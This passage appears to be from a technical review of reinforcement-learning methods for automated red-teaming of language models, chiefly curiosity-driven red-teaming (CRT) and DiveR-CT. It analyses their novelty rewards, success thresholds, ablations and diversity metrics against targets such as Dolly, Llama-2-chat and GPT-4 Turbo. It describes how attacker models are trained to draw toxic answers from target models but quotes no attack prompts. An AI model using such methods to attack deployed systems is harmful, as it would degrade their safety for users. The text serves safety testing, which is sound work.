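where Z is again a constant. The entropy bonus raises the number that divides the reward from 0.001 to 0.011. This number acts like a temperature: the higher it is, the more evenly the attacker spreads its probability. The reward gap of 0.01 that multiplied the odds by about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone now multiplies them by e^0.91, or about 2.5.

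So the entropy bonus largely stops trivial differences in score from determining which prompt the attacker writes, but it doesn't help much with larger ones. A gap of 0.1 still multiplies the odds by about 9,000, so an attacker would almost never write a prompt that scores 0.7 if it has an equally novel one that scores 0.8.

These figures depend heavily on the entropy weight. Zhao and colleagues say they used CRT's hyperparameters, but their settings table lists an entropy weight of 0.001, a tenth of CRT's. Zheng and colleagues also use 0.001. If the bonus enters in the same way, the temperature is 0.002 and a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Their versions of CRT may therefore amplify small differences more than the original does.

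The entropy bonus also weakens the starting model's preference for fluent English by lowering the exponent on π_ref, β / (β + λ_E). With CRT's weights, the exponent is 1/11, and the preference almost disappears. If the starting model is a million times more likely to write one prompt than another and the two have equal rewards, the best attacker writes the first only about 3.5 times as often. Since there are vastly more nonsensical strings of words than sensible ones, this could push the attacker towards nonsense.

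This helps explain the separate gibberish penalty. If the detector gives a prompt a 100% probability of being gibberish, the prompt loses a full point of reward, which divides its odds by e^91, far more than the weakened KL term could. The film-review task has no such penalty, but its attacker adds at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) and samples only from the more probable ones at each step, which should keep out some gibberish.

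### A goal that keeps moving

The formula also implies that, if the history never changed, the novelty terms would concentrate the attacker's output on whichever successful prompt is least similar to the history. If two prompts succeed equally often but have embedding similarities to the history of 0.3 and 0.4, the gap is again 0.1, so the best attacker would write the less similar prompt about 9,000 times as often as the other. A novelty reward on its own therefore doesn't make the attacker's output varied at any one moment.

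The attacker's prompts vary over time because the history grows. As the attacker repeats the prompt with the highest reward, copies of it enter the history and its reward falls until another prompt has a higher one. Suppose three prompts succeed equally often and have nothing in common. Each prompt's average similarity to the history then equals its share of the history. If these shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the third prompt has the smallest penalty, and the attacker should write it until its share catches up with the second's. If the attacker always adjusted promptly, the shares would eventually even out at a third each, although at any moment it might be writing almost only one of the prompts.

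A fixed reward has no such effect, since the best prompt stays the same throughout training. This is also why Hong and colleagues judge a method by all the prompts it generated during training instead of by the final attacker. A measure like Tava's, which samples from an attacker at a single point in training, could miss much of the variety that builds up over the run.

Novelty scores from different points in training are hard to compare because each prompt is scored against a growing history. The same prompt may get a high score early in training and a low one later. Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using scores logged during training to measure diversity, and instead recalculate every prompt's score against the final history.

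### Why an averaged reward stagnates

This mechanism only works if writing a prompt noticeably lowers its reward. Zhao and colleagues argue that with an averaged similarity it soon stops doing so. Let t be the number of prompts in the history and s the average similarity of some prompt to them. If the attacker then writes a near-copy, whose similarity to the original is 1 − ε for some tiny ε, the near-copy's similarity to the older prompts is practically unchanged. Its average similarity to the enlarged history is

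( t · s + 1 − ε ) / ( t + 1 )

Subtracting s and reversing the sign gives the change in the novelty reward from the original to the near-copy:

Δ = − ( 1 − ε − s ) / ( t + 1 )

Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, Δ lies between (ε − 2)/(t + 1) and ε/(t + 1). Both bounds approach zero as the history grows, so late in training the attacker can repeat itself with almost no penalty.

For example, an outlier (a prompt unlike most of the others) might have an average similarity of 0.2 to a history of 10,000 prompts. Writing it once more lowers its reward by only 0.00008. A hundred copies raise its average similarity to (2,000 + 100)/10,100, or about 0.208. The attacker would have to write it 6,000 times to raise the average to 0.5. If the history held only 100 prompts, a hundred copies would raise the average from 0.2 to 0.6.

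A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. If all the vectors have length 1, the average similarity is

(1/t) Σ φ(x) · φ(x′) = φ(x) · m

where m is the average of all the vectors in the history. The embedding reward has reduced the whole history to one vector, and each new prompt moves that vector only 1/(t + 1) of the way towards itself. The direction that counts as most novel therefore hardly changes from one update to the next, and the attacker can keep moving in that direction without losing much reward. Zhao and colleagues report that their CRT runs did drift mainly in one direction.

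Averaging can also hide crowding completely. If embeddings were compass directions, and half the history pointed north and half south, the average vector would be zero. Another copy of a northern prompt would then get the same reward as the first prompt to point east. Real sentence embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but the example shows that the average does not indicate whether a particular region is already full.

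This argument applies only to the embedding term. A verbatim copy immediately gets the maximum n-gram overlap, which can lower the reward by up to a full point, so the complete CRT objective still discourages literal repetition, however long the history is. Zhao and colleagues accept this and keep the n-gram term. The danger is repetition in new words, which the n-gram term largely misses and the averaged embedding term barely penalises.

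The argument also fails if CRT really used the printed sum, because each copy would then lower the outlier's reward by about 1, no matter how many prompts were in the history. But in a history of 10,000 prompts, a prompt with an average similarity of 0.2 would earn 1,000 more reward than one with 0.3. The sum would replace stagnation with a worse problem, because success would hardly affect the reward.

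The bound describes how the reward changes after one near-copy, not what the attacker does next. A small drop can still change the attacker's behaviour if the alternatives are almost equally good. At a temperature of 0.011, the drop of 0.008 after a hundred copies roughly halves the outlier's odds. This effect is weak, and random variation in the classifier's scores could easily mask it.

### Comparing with the nearest neighbours

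Zhao and colleagues' first repair is to compare each prompt only with the k stored prompts most similar to it:

B_near(x) = − (1/k) Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ), summed over the k nearest neighbours of x in H

They use k = 16, so the number of comparisons that count towards the reward now stays fixed as the history grows. Suppose the outlier's 16 nearest neighbours, which are closer to it than the average stored prompt, each have a similarity of 0.5 to it. The table shows how each measure changes as copies enter the history.

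| Copies added | Average similarity to the whole history | Average similarity to the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.201 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.201 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 1.00 |

Each of the first 16 copies replaces one of the old neighbours and lowers the reward by about 0.03, nearly 400 times the drop under the averaged reward. After 16 copies, all the neighbours are copies and the reward is at its minimum of −1. Zhao and colleagues collect 256 prompts per batch, so a single batch of near-copies would use up a prompt's novelty.

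Their proof of this assumes that the attacker's next k prompts are nearly identical to the original, about as far from its old neighbours as it is, and closer to it than the furthest of those neighbours. These assumptions are reasonable for an attacker that is stuck on one idea. They apply less well to one that drifts slowly, changing each prompt just enough to stay a little way from the last 16. Such an attacker might keep its reward fairly high while exploring only a small range of prompts.

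The repair also depends entirely on the encoder. If two prompts use the same trick on different subjects, the encoder may place them far apart, and the second will count as new. Detecting the repeated trick would require a reward based on style or strategy, and changing the number of neighbours would not help.

Choosing k involves a trade-off. With k = 1, a single near-copy removes nearly all the novelty, which might drive the attacker away from a promising region before it has explored it. If k equals the size of the history, the reward is the old average again. With a small k, the reward also stops reflecting how crowded a region is after the first few prompts. Once a tactic has 16 near-copies in the history, the 17th gets about the same novelty reward as the 17,000th would. If a long run fills most of the regions the attacker can reach, the reward will be close to its minimum almost everywhere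 and will again provide little guidance.

There is a deeper reason for looking at neighbours, which connects novelty back to entropy. Zheng and colleagues use a standard estimate of how densely the history fills the space around a prompt. If κ is the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour, N the size of the history and d the number of dimensions,

density near x ≈ k / ( N · κ^d )

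Apart from constants, the negative logarithm of this density is proportional to ln κ, and its average over the history estimates the history's entropy. Rewarding prompts for being far from their neighbours therefore encourages the attacker to spread the whole history evenly over the space of embeddings, whereas the ordinary entropy bonus encourages the current attacker to spread its probability evenly over strings of words. Zheng and colleagues built their own novelty reward from ln κ.

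### A success threshold with self-adjusting weights

DiveR-CT's second change concerns success. Zhao and colleagues see little reason to prefer an answer with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, since the classifier is imperfect and a person might well rank the two the other way round. Training the attacker to maximise the score restricts its choice of prompts for the sake of differences that may mean nothing. They therefore turn success from a goal into a requirement. If D(x) stands for the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, p(y) for the classifier's score and g(x) for the probability of gibberish, the task is to

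maximise E[ D(x) ], subject to E[ p(y) ] ≥ 0.7 and E[ g(x) ] ≤ 0.1

They also tried success thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. (The gibberish limit here is the likely intention. As printed, their cost for gibberish is never positive, so it could never exceed a limit of 0.1.)

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each requirement:

E[ D(x) + λ_s ( p(y) − 0.7 ) − λ_g ( g(x) − 0.1 ) ]

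The attacker's parameters change to raise this quantity, while the weights λ_s and λ_g, which can't be negative, change to lower it. If the attacker misses the success threshold, λ_s rises and success counts for more in the next update. If the attacker exceeds the threshold, λ_s falls and diversity counts for more. Leaving out a small momentum term, the rule for a threshold of 0.7 is

λ_s ← λ_s · exp( 0.2 · λ_s · ( 0.7 − average p in the batch ) )

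The weight starts at 1. If the average score in a batch is 0.5, the weight rises to 1.04, and it doubles after about 13 such batches in a row. If the average is 0.9, it falls to 0.96. The learning algorithm also divides everything by 1 + λ_s + λ_g so the total weight stays constant. At the start, diversity, success and fluency each get a third of the total.

The mathematics doesn't quite match the motivation. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the requirement applies to the average score, not to each prompt. An attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 with prompts that all score 0.7, or with 70% that score 1 and 30% that score 0. Whenever λ_s is above zero, a score of 0.96 also earns 0.13 times λ_s more than a score of 0.83. Both scores would earn the same reward if it were capped for each prompt, for example by counting every score above 0.5 as 0.5.

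For a fixed history, the best attacker under a threshold is also the best attacker for some fixed weight on success, because the terms that depend on the attacker's probabilities are either linear or concave. In principle, a tester could therefore get the same result from CRT's objective by finding the right weight. In practice, nobody knows this weight in advance. It depends on how hard the target is to attack, and it changes as the history grows and the novelty rewards fall. The threshold formulation finds the weight automatically, which addresses the tuning problem that Hong and colleagues raised. The fix they proposed, EIPO, puts success first, whereas DiveR-CT requires only a set amount of success and devotes the remaining effort to diversity.

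This repair works only if the attacker can reach the threshold, and an average score of 0.7 may be impossible against a very robust target. The weight on success would then climb to its cap, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10. If the gibberish weight were still 1, success would take up 83% of the total weight and diversity only 8%, so the attacker would have almost as much incentive to repeat its few successes as one trained without a novelty reward. Choosing a sensible threshold therefore still requires some idea of how vulnerable the target is. It also requires a classifier whose scores mean roughly the same thing across different kinds of answer.

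Self-adjusting weights can also overshoot. The success weight keeps rising until the attacker meets the threshold, by which time it is too high, and then it keeps falling until the attacker misses the threshold again. Zhao and colleagues saw this oscillation in their training records and consider it useful. They need varied prompts more than a reliable attacker, and they believe each dip in success acts as a small reset that lets the attacker drop one tactic and succeed again with another. This is plausible, but they don't report a comparison with a smoothly changing weight.

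Zheng and colleagues had more trouble with a similar rule for the gibberish weight. They found that it depended heavily on the learning rate, and that a poor choice made the weight swing severely and training unstable. Their alternative moves the weight towards 1 when the attacker exceeds the limit and towards 0 otherwise, which they found much steadier. But because the weight can never exceed 1, it works only if a moderate penalty is always enough. The two groups' views are compatible because they were mostly looking at different requirements. Letting success drop temporarily may give the attacker room to explore, but even a temporary rise in gibberish mostly wastes prompts.

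## Experiments by the method's inventors

Hong and colleagues presented the first evidence for CRT at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, claiming greater coverage than earlier methods with equal or better success. The attacker in every experiment was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. In the film-review task, the target was another GPT-2 of the same size, further trained on film reviews because the plain version continued them less coherently. In the instruction task, the targets were GPT2-alpaca, a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. None of these targets had received the preference training that developers use to discourage toxic answers, and all are far weaker than current models.

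Every method trained for the same number of epochs (training rounds), so each could query the target equally often. The first method to keep its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row determined that number. The film-review runs lasted 1,000 epochs, or about 100,000 prompts, and the instruction runs lasted 300 epochs, or about 40,000 prompts.

The team ran each method with three random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results with replacement. If they resampled whole runs, as is usual, the intervals are less reliable than the 95% label suggests. There are 27 equally likely ways to resample three runs, and one of them picks the lowest run all three times. That is 3.7% of cases, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. It misses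 the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time.

### The baselines

The main baseline was the method of Perez and colleagues, which rewarded the attacker only for success, with a KL penalty but no reward for variety. Two other baselines involved no training. In zero-shot prompting, the untrained attacker received a sentence asking it to provoke a toxic reply. Few-shot prompting added examples from the zero-shot prompts, favouring those that had drawn more toxic replies. Both were probably easy to beat, since a small GPT-2 without instruction training is bad at following instructions.

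In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) rewarded the attacker for spreading out the embeddings within each batch of prompts, because attackers in earlier studies had collapsed into repeating similar prompts. As a baseline, they trained a larger version of GPT-2 without this reward to draw false claims from a version of GPT-3. It wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

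Hong and colleagues call their version of this baseline RL+TDiv and say it rewards variety in the target's responses. But the reward that Casper and colleagues describe uses the target's embeddings of the prompts, so RL+TDiv may not be quite the method they proposed. As Hong and colleagues describe it, RL+TDiv also differs from CRT in two ways. It compares responses instead of prompts, and it compares them only within the current batch. The experiments don't include a version of CRT with its history limited to the current batch, which would have isolated the effect of memory.

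### How the scores work

Hong and colleagues measured success over all the prompts generated during training. They measured diversity among the prompts that succeeded at a given toxicity threshold, using one minus Self-BLEU (for runs of two to five words) and one minus embedding similarity. They averaged each metric over 100 random subsets of 100 prompts, then repeated this at other thresholds to get a curve for each method.

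The subset size has to be fixed because Self-BLEU rises as a set grows and each prompt has more chances to overlap with others. Otherwise, a method with more successes would look more repetitive. But fixing the size also hides how many different prompts a method has found. Suppose one attacker found 500 distinct successful prompts and another found 50,000, and each wrote all of its prompts equally often. A random subset of 100 would contain about 91 distinct prompts from the first attacker and almost 100 from the second. If the prompts in each pool were otherwise equally dissimilar, the two diversity scores would be nearly the same, even though the second attacker had found 100 times as many prompts.

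### Success and diversity

The table compares the results of CRT and success-only training. It includes three later targets: Vicuna-7B, an open chat model; GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a commercial OpenAI model; and Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator.

| Target | CRT's success | CRT's diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (film reviews) | Similar | Much higher on both measures |
| GPT2-alpaca | Higher at every threshold | Higher, but success-only training also scored well on embeddings |
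| Dolly-v2-7B | Higher at every threshold | Higher on both measures |
| Vicuna-7B | Comparable | Higher on both measures |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Comparable | Higher on both measures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Comparable | Much higher on both measures |

A small attacker model also got Llama 2, which had been through preference training, to produce 196 answers that a classifier rated toxic.

Success-only training against GPT2-alpaca produced prompts with high embedding diversity, but few of them passed the higher toxicity thresholds. An attacker that has learned little still produces diverse prompts because it stays close to its varied starting model, so diversity scores mean little without success rates.

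The higher success on the instruction tasks surprised the team, since a reward for novelty might be expected to distract the attacker. They hypothesize that effective prompts are harder to find in these tasks, so an attacker that explores more finds more of them. The runs against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct lend this some support. Four attackers rewarded only for success, identical except for the random seed, found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 unique prompts whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Two succeeded often but with little variety, while the other two produced varied prompts that mostly failed. Whether success-only training found effective prompts seems to have depended largely on luck.

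CRT found about 50,000 such prompts with the same budget of 120,000, or roughly 42%. Hong and colleagues reported around 500 for the baselines, but this understates the best success-only run, which found about a sixth as many as CRT. RL+TDiv produced a higher proportion of toxic responses than CRT against both Vicuna and GPT-3.5, mostly by repeating the same prompts.

Incomplete sentences may also explain at least some of CRT's success against Dolly. Hong and colleagues noticed that CRT sometimes wrote them, and that Dolly tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions. The attacker could write at most 20 tokens, so any longer prompt was cut off. If many of the successes relied on Dolly continuing the text, CRT had found one weakness and written many different prompts that exploited it. Hong and colleagues don't report how many successes did.

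### Which parts of the method matter

Hong and colleagues then tested other ways of making the attacker more varied and removed CRT's terms one at a time. All these ablations used the film-review task.

The inventors first varied the KL weight, which Perez and colleagues had used to control variety. Raising it above 0.001 made the prompts more diverse but less successful, because a strong penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which is varied but hasn't learned to attack. No weight they tried matched CRT on both diversity and success, so it is unlikely that CRT won only because the success-only baseline had a badly chosen KL weight.

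Raising the sampling temperature is another simple way to get more variety. Temperature controls how strongly a language model favours its most probable next word. If the model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7, which the main experiments used, changes them to about 96% and 4%, while 2.0 changes them to 75% and 25%. Training the success-only attacker at higher temperatures, up to 2.0, increased diversity, but diversity stayed far below CRT's.

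One reason may be that the attacker can learn to offset the higher temperature. Temperature divides the model's internal score for each word, so an attacker that doubles all its scores exactly cancels a temperature of 2.0. Training that rewards only success encourages this once the attacker has found a prompt that works. The result is therefore evidence against replacing a novelty reward with noisier sampling, at least over the range tested.

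The next comparison tested CRT's terms separately and in combination. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and embedding diversity but left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged. Both novelty rewards increased diversity, and the n-gram reward improved both Self-BLEU and embedding diversity. All three terms together gave the highest diversity, with about the same success as the other combinations. Most of CRT's gain in this task must therefore come from the novelty rewards, since the entropy bonus alone achieved so little.

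It is less certain how well this result applies to other attackers. In Microsoft's AdvGRPO experiment, an entropy bonus did lower Self-BLEU, though attacks succeeded somewhat less often. That attacker was a hundred times larger than the film-review attacker and wrote whole scenarios, while the film-review attacker could add only ten tokens. Ten tokens may be too few for an entropy bonus to change the wording much.

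Finally, Hong and colleagues varied the weight of each term. A weight of 1.0 worked best for both novelty rewards. The entropy weight made little difference until it reached 1.0, when success dropped considerably. The formula for the optimum with a frozen history explains why the drop is abrupt. At an entropy weight of 0.01, the attacker's effective temperature is 0.011, and it is overwhelmingly more likely to generate a prompt that scores 0.9 higher than another. At a weight of 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 7,400. At 1.0, it multiplies them by only 2.5, and since prompts that fail vastly outnumber those that succeed, the attacker spends most of its attempts on failures. CRT's results therefore don't depend on a finely tuned entropy weight, but too much randomness makes the attacker less successful.

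The ablations used the film review task, where CRT was no more successful than the baselines, so they can't show which terms raised success on the instruction tasks. The novelty rewards are the obvious candidates, but the entropy bonus could have contributed too, since it also keeps an attacker from settling too early. Testing this would have required repeating the ablations against GPT2-alpaca or Dolly.

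### Rewarding and measuring the same thing

CRT rewards its attacker for low Self-BLEU and low embedding similarity, and the experiments use the same two measures to assess diversity. Hong and colleagues print the cosine with squared vector lengths in the formulas for both the reward and the metric. None of the baselines was rewarded for lowering either score, so CRT had a built-in advantage.

CRT's better diversity score is still informative. The reward compares each prompt with all earlier ones, including failures, while the diversity score compares only successful prompts with one another. An attacker could therefore have earned its novelty reward from odd prompts that failed while succeeding only with a few familiar ones. CRT's successful prompts were varied, so it lowered the similarity scores without giving up success, which neither a higher temperature nor a different KL weight had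 achieved.

Showing that CRT's prompts are more varied in a broader sense would require a measure that the attacker wasn't trained on. A few results come close to providing one. The n-gram reward raised embedding diversity when the attacker had no embedding reward, although new words tend to change an embedding even if the idea stays the same. CRT also drew more varied responses from Dolly than RL+TDiv did, despite having no reward for this. But a response usually shares the subject of its prompt, so different prompts would produce different responses whether or not they exposed different weaknesses.

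The count of 50,000 unique prompts is not fully independent of CRT's training, which heavily penalises exact copies. Any attacker trained under that penalty should produce many unique strings. Hong and colleagues counted two prompts as different unless they matched exactly, so changing one word was enough. The count does show that the baselines repeated prompts word for word, which the subset scores partly obscure.

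In the paper's examples of successful prompts against Dolly, eight of the nine from success-only training asked for the difference between two groups of people. Eight of the nine from RL+TDiv were practically the same question, which Dolly answered in different ways. CRT's nine were all worded differently and covered a wider range of subjects, but at least five were about sex. Nine hand-picked prompts can't show how common any theme was, but they suggest that CRT avoided the baselines' crude repetition while still favouring certain subjects, both of which are compatible with high diversity scores.

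Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier studies in this field for not removing gibberish before scoring, and this criticism applies to Hong and colleagues' paper. It matters most for film reviews, where CRT had no gibberish penalty and nonsense could have counted as both successful and diverse. In the instruction task, every method learned to keep most of its prompts readable. Zheng and colleagues also object to measuring diversity by the novelty rewards logged during training, but Hong and colleagues calculated diversity afterwards, from the successful prompts alone.

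### The whole training pool and the final attacker

Both scores cover everything an attacker wrote during training, so they are weak evidence of what the finished attacker would write. Three imaginary attackers whose prompts always succeed illustrate the difference. Suppose prompts on the same topic are identical and prompts on different topics have nothing in common, so the distance between two prompts is either 0 or 1.

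| Attacker | Average distance, whole run | Average distance, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes about one topic for a tenth of the run, then moves to the next | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mixes the same ten topics throughout | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Writes about a new topic every time for a tenth of the run, then repeats one prompt | 0.19 | 0 |

The first two attackers get the same score for the whole run, although the first writes about only one topic at a time. A novelty reward with a growing history encourages an attacker to move from topic to topic in this way, so CRT's high diversity could come from an attacker that was varied throughout, one that moved between narrow sets of prompts, or something in between. Hong and colleagues don't report a separate diversity score for the final attacker, which would help distinguish these cases.

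In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) explain why curious agents in general can explore widely over a training run even if they don't at any one point in it. They treat training as alternating between calculating a novelty reward from the agent's experience so far and training the agent to maximize that reward. For any fixed reward, there is a best strategy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, so a single round does not have to produce an agent that explores widely. When the reward is updated, the agent moves to other states, so it visits a wide range of them over the whole run.

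In a small grid world, Lee and colleagues saw the agent alternate between the left and right halves as the novelty reward adjusted to its behavior. Their remedy is to save the agent at many stages of training and pick one of the saved versions at random for each new attempt. In a simulated robot-arm task, their method found hidden goals faster with this averaging. Without it, the method did about as well as the earlier curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues. The argument applies only loosely to CRT, because the KL penalty and entropy bonus stop the attacker from becoming completely predictable. But these terms are weak at the weights CRT uses, and a red-teamer could easily adopt the remedy by saving copies of the attacker during training and drawing prompts from all of them.

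The appropriate measurement depends on whether the tester wants to keep the prompts or the attacker. A developer who needs a list of failures to repair the target can use every successful prompt from the run, whether the attacker found them all at once or one group after another, so scoring the whole pool is the right choice. A developer who wants to reuse the attacker on the next version of the target without retraining it needs to know how varied its current output is, which the published scores don't measure.

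Pooling also affects the success scores. Suppose two attackers each write 40,000 prompts. One fails on its first 10,000 and the other on its first 20,000, and both succeed 80% of the time after that. Their scores for the whole run are 60% and 40%. CRT's higher success on the instruction tasks could therefore reflect a faster start rather than a stronger attacker at the end. A faster start would still fit the team's hypothesis about exploration and be useful to anyone paying for each query to the target.

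### Weights chosen on one task

Hong and colleagues concede that the novelty weights need tuning. They tuned theirs on the film-review task, so the other targets provide a fairer test of CRT. With the same weights, CRT was more diverse against each of those targets, which included models up to 50 times larger and an image generator. All of those runs used the same 137-million-parameter attacker, however, so they don't show whether the weights suit a larger one.

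Other researchers have often adopted the published settings without checking this. For its CRT baseline, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the original weights of 0.01 for entropy and 1 for each novelty reward, but compares new prompts only with the last ten batches. A tactic the attacker last used eleven batches earlier would therefore count as new again, which makes it easier for the attacker to cycle between a few tactics.

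*TriPlay-RL* (2026) also borrows both novelty terms but rescales them. It compares each new successful prompt only with earlier successes and converts the similarity score s into a penalty of e^(ks) − 1, with k = ln(11/6) chosen to make the penalty comparable in scale to the attacker's other rewards. The penalty is 0.83 for a similarity of 1 and 0.35 for a similarity of 0.5, so close copies receive disproportionately larger penalties.

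Changes like these alter the balance between novelty and success, a balance that Hong and colleagues say needs tuning. If CRT does badly in another group's experiment, the cause may be the method itself, weights carried over from a small GPT-2, or a shortened history.

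## Comparisons run by other research groups

Most of the outside evidence on CRT comes from groups that ran it as a baseline for their own method. They had less reason than its inventors to tune it carefully, so a bad result for CRT in these studies is weaker evidence than a good one. Their results differ widely. In one comparison, CRT raised the average embedding distance between prompts nearly twelvefold with almost no drop in success. In another, it drew no harmful answers from two of the five targets.

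### The closest replication

Zhao and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They changed CRT's set-up as little as possible and trained every method for the same number of steps, with three random seeds each. The target was again a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. A prompt counted as successful if the classifier scored the target's answer above 0.5. They measured diversity only among successful prompts.

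CRT and DiveR-CT trade different amounts of success for diversity, so Zhao and colleagues compared them at three levels of success. They ran DiveR-CT with three thresholds, then lowered CRT's weight on success until its success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's at each one. In this table, higher numbers always mean more diversity.

| Method | Success | Self-BLEU diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
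|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only training | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| CRT, success weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| CRT, success weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| CRT, success weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

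The inventors' main finding holds up well here. With its original weights, CRT lost less than two percentage points of success and went from almost no diversity to a good deal of it on every measure. (The Vendi scores are fractions, apparently because Zhao and colleagues divided them by the number of prompts.)

How much DiveR-CT improves on CRT's diversity depends on the measure. At the highest level of success, its Self-BLEU diversity was 31% higher than CRT's and its Vendi score 45% higher, but its mean embedding distance was only 5% higher, which is less than the variation between CRT's own runs. Su and colleagues advised against using mean pairwise distances like this last one.

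Lowering CRT's weight on success from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced its success rate by about 18 percentage points. Self-BLEU diversity rose from 0.570 to 0.802, but mean embedding distance barely changed and the Vendi score rose only slightly, so the added diversity seems to have been mostly in wording. DiveR-CT improved on both embedding measures as its threshold fell, but those gains were also small.

The ranking was also the same when Zhao and colleagues replaced the original classifier with Llama Guard 2, a newer safety classifier from Meta. The Vendi scores were 0.010 for success-only training, 0.070 for CRT and 0.110 for DiveR-CT.

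### How much the nearest neighbours contribute

DiveR-CT changes CRT in two main ways. It measures novelty against the 16 nearest neighbours, and it adjusts the weight on success automatically. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, keeping the success threshold at 0.7, to test the prediction that averaging over the whole history makes the novelty reward stagnate.

| Neighbours compared | Success | Self-BLEU diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
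|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| 16 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Whole history | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |

Comparing with the whole history gave the highest mean embedding distance and the lowest Self-BLEU diversity. The high embedding distance is unsurprising because that reward is almost the same quantity as the metric. Using sixteen neighbours gave the best Vendi score, but its lead over the whole history was 0.006, less than the variation of about 0.01 between runs. If averaging does make the reward stagnate, it did only modest harm over a run of this length.

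Zhao and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributes. CRT with a success weight of 0.4 averages over the whole history, like the last row of the ablation, and succeeds equally often. Its Vendi score was 0.084. Adding the self-adjusting weights raises this to 0.117, and switching to 16 neighbours raises it to 0.123, so the neighbours account for about 15% of the improvement. (DiveR-CT also turns the gibberish penalty into a limit, but undoing that change lowered the score only to 0.120.)

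The neighbours account for more of the gain when the changes are made in the other order. At the lowest level of success, CRT scored 0.083, CRT with 16 neighbours 0.102 and full DiveR-CT 0.128, so the neighbours contributed about 42% of the gain. With three runs per version, neither percentage is precise, but in both orders the larger part of the gain came from the way DiveR-CT balances success against novelty.

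The same experiment exposed a weakness of fixed weights. A weight that balances success against novelty may no longer do so when novelty is calculated differently. When Zhao and colleagues gave CRT the 16-neighbour reward and left its success weight at 0.4, its success rate fell from 69% to 48%.

### Targets with safety training

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on two chat models trained to avoid toxic answers, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They left CRT's success weight at 1.0 and set DiveR-CT's threshold to 0.6 to match the success rate of success-only training. CRT's success rate dropped sharply on both targets, and DiveR-CT achieved higher success and diversity than CRT.

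Zhao and colleagues blame the fixed weight. This is plausible because CRT rewards unusual prompts even when they fail, and prompts fail more often against these targets. A higher success weight might have helped, but they didn't report trying one here, although they had tuned that weight for the main comparison. The result shows that CRT's default weights don't suit harder targets, but it doesn't show how well CRT could do with better weights.

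Alex Beutel and three colleagues at OpenAI, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used a stronger target, GPT-4 Turbo, which was a leading model in 2024, and much larger attackers, about the size of GPT-3.5. Each attacker received a specific harmful goal and an example request. After training on 5,000 such goals, it made ten attempts at each of 654 new ones. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine which answers counted as failures.

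| Attacker | Diversity (mean embedding distance) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no attack training | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Success-only training | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity baseline (CRT) | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |

The novelty reward quadrupled diversity here, but diversity was still only a third of what the untrained attacker achieved. The average success rate also fell by 27 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of each attacker. If 0.42 is the standard deviation, at least one of the three CRT attackers must have succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts or fewer. Success rates of 93%, 93% and 21%, for example, would give the reported mean and spread. CRT may therefore have worked well twice and poorly once.

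The weights copied from a small GPT-2 attacker and the ten-batch history may both have hurt CRT's results. For consistency, Beutel and colleagues kept a length penalty in every method, including the two baselines. Their method, which also rewards the attacker for pursuing its assigned goal, produced more varied attacks than CRT.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another group tries to avoid collapse without a novelty reward. They train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, an attacker that maximised its reward would always write the first, while a GFlowNet attacker would write them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time.

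Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, define the reward of a prompt x as

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[ log p(y) ] ) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

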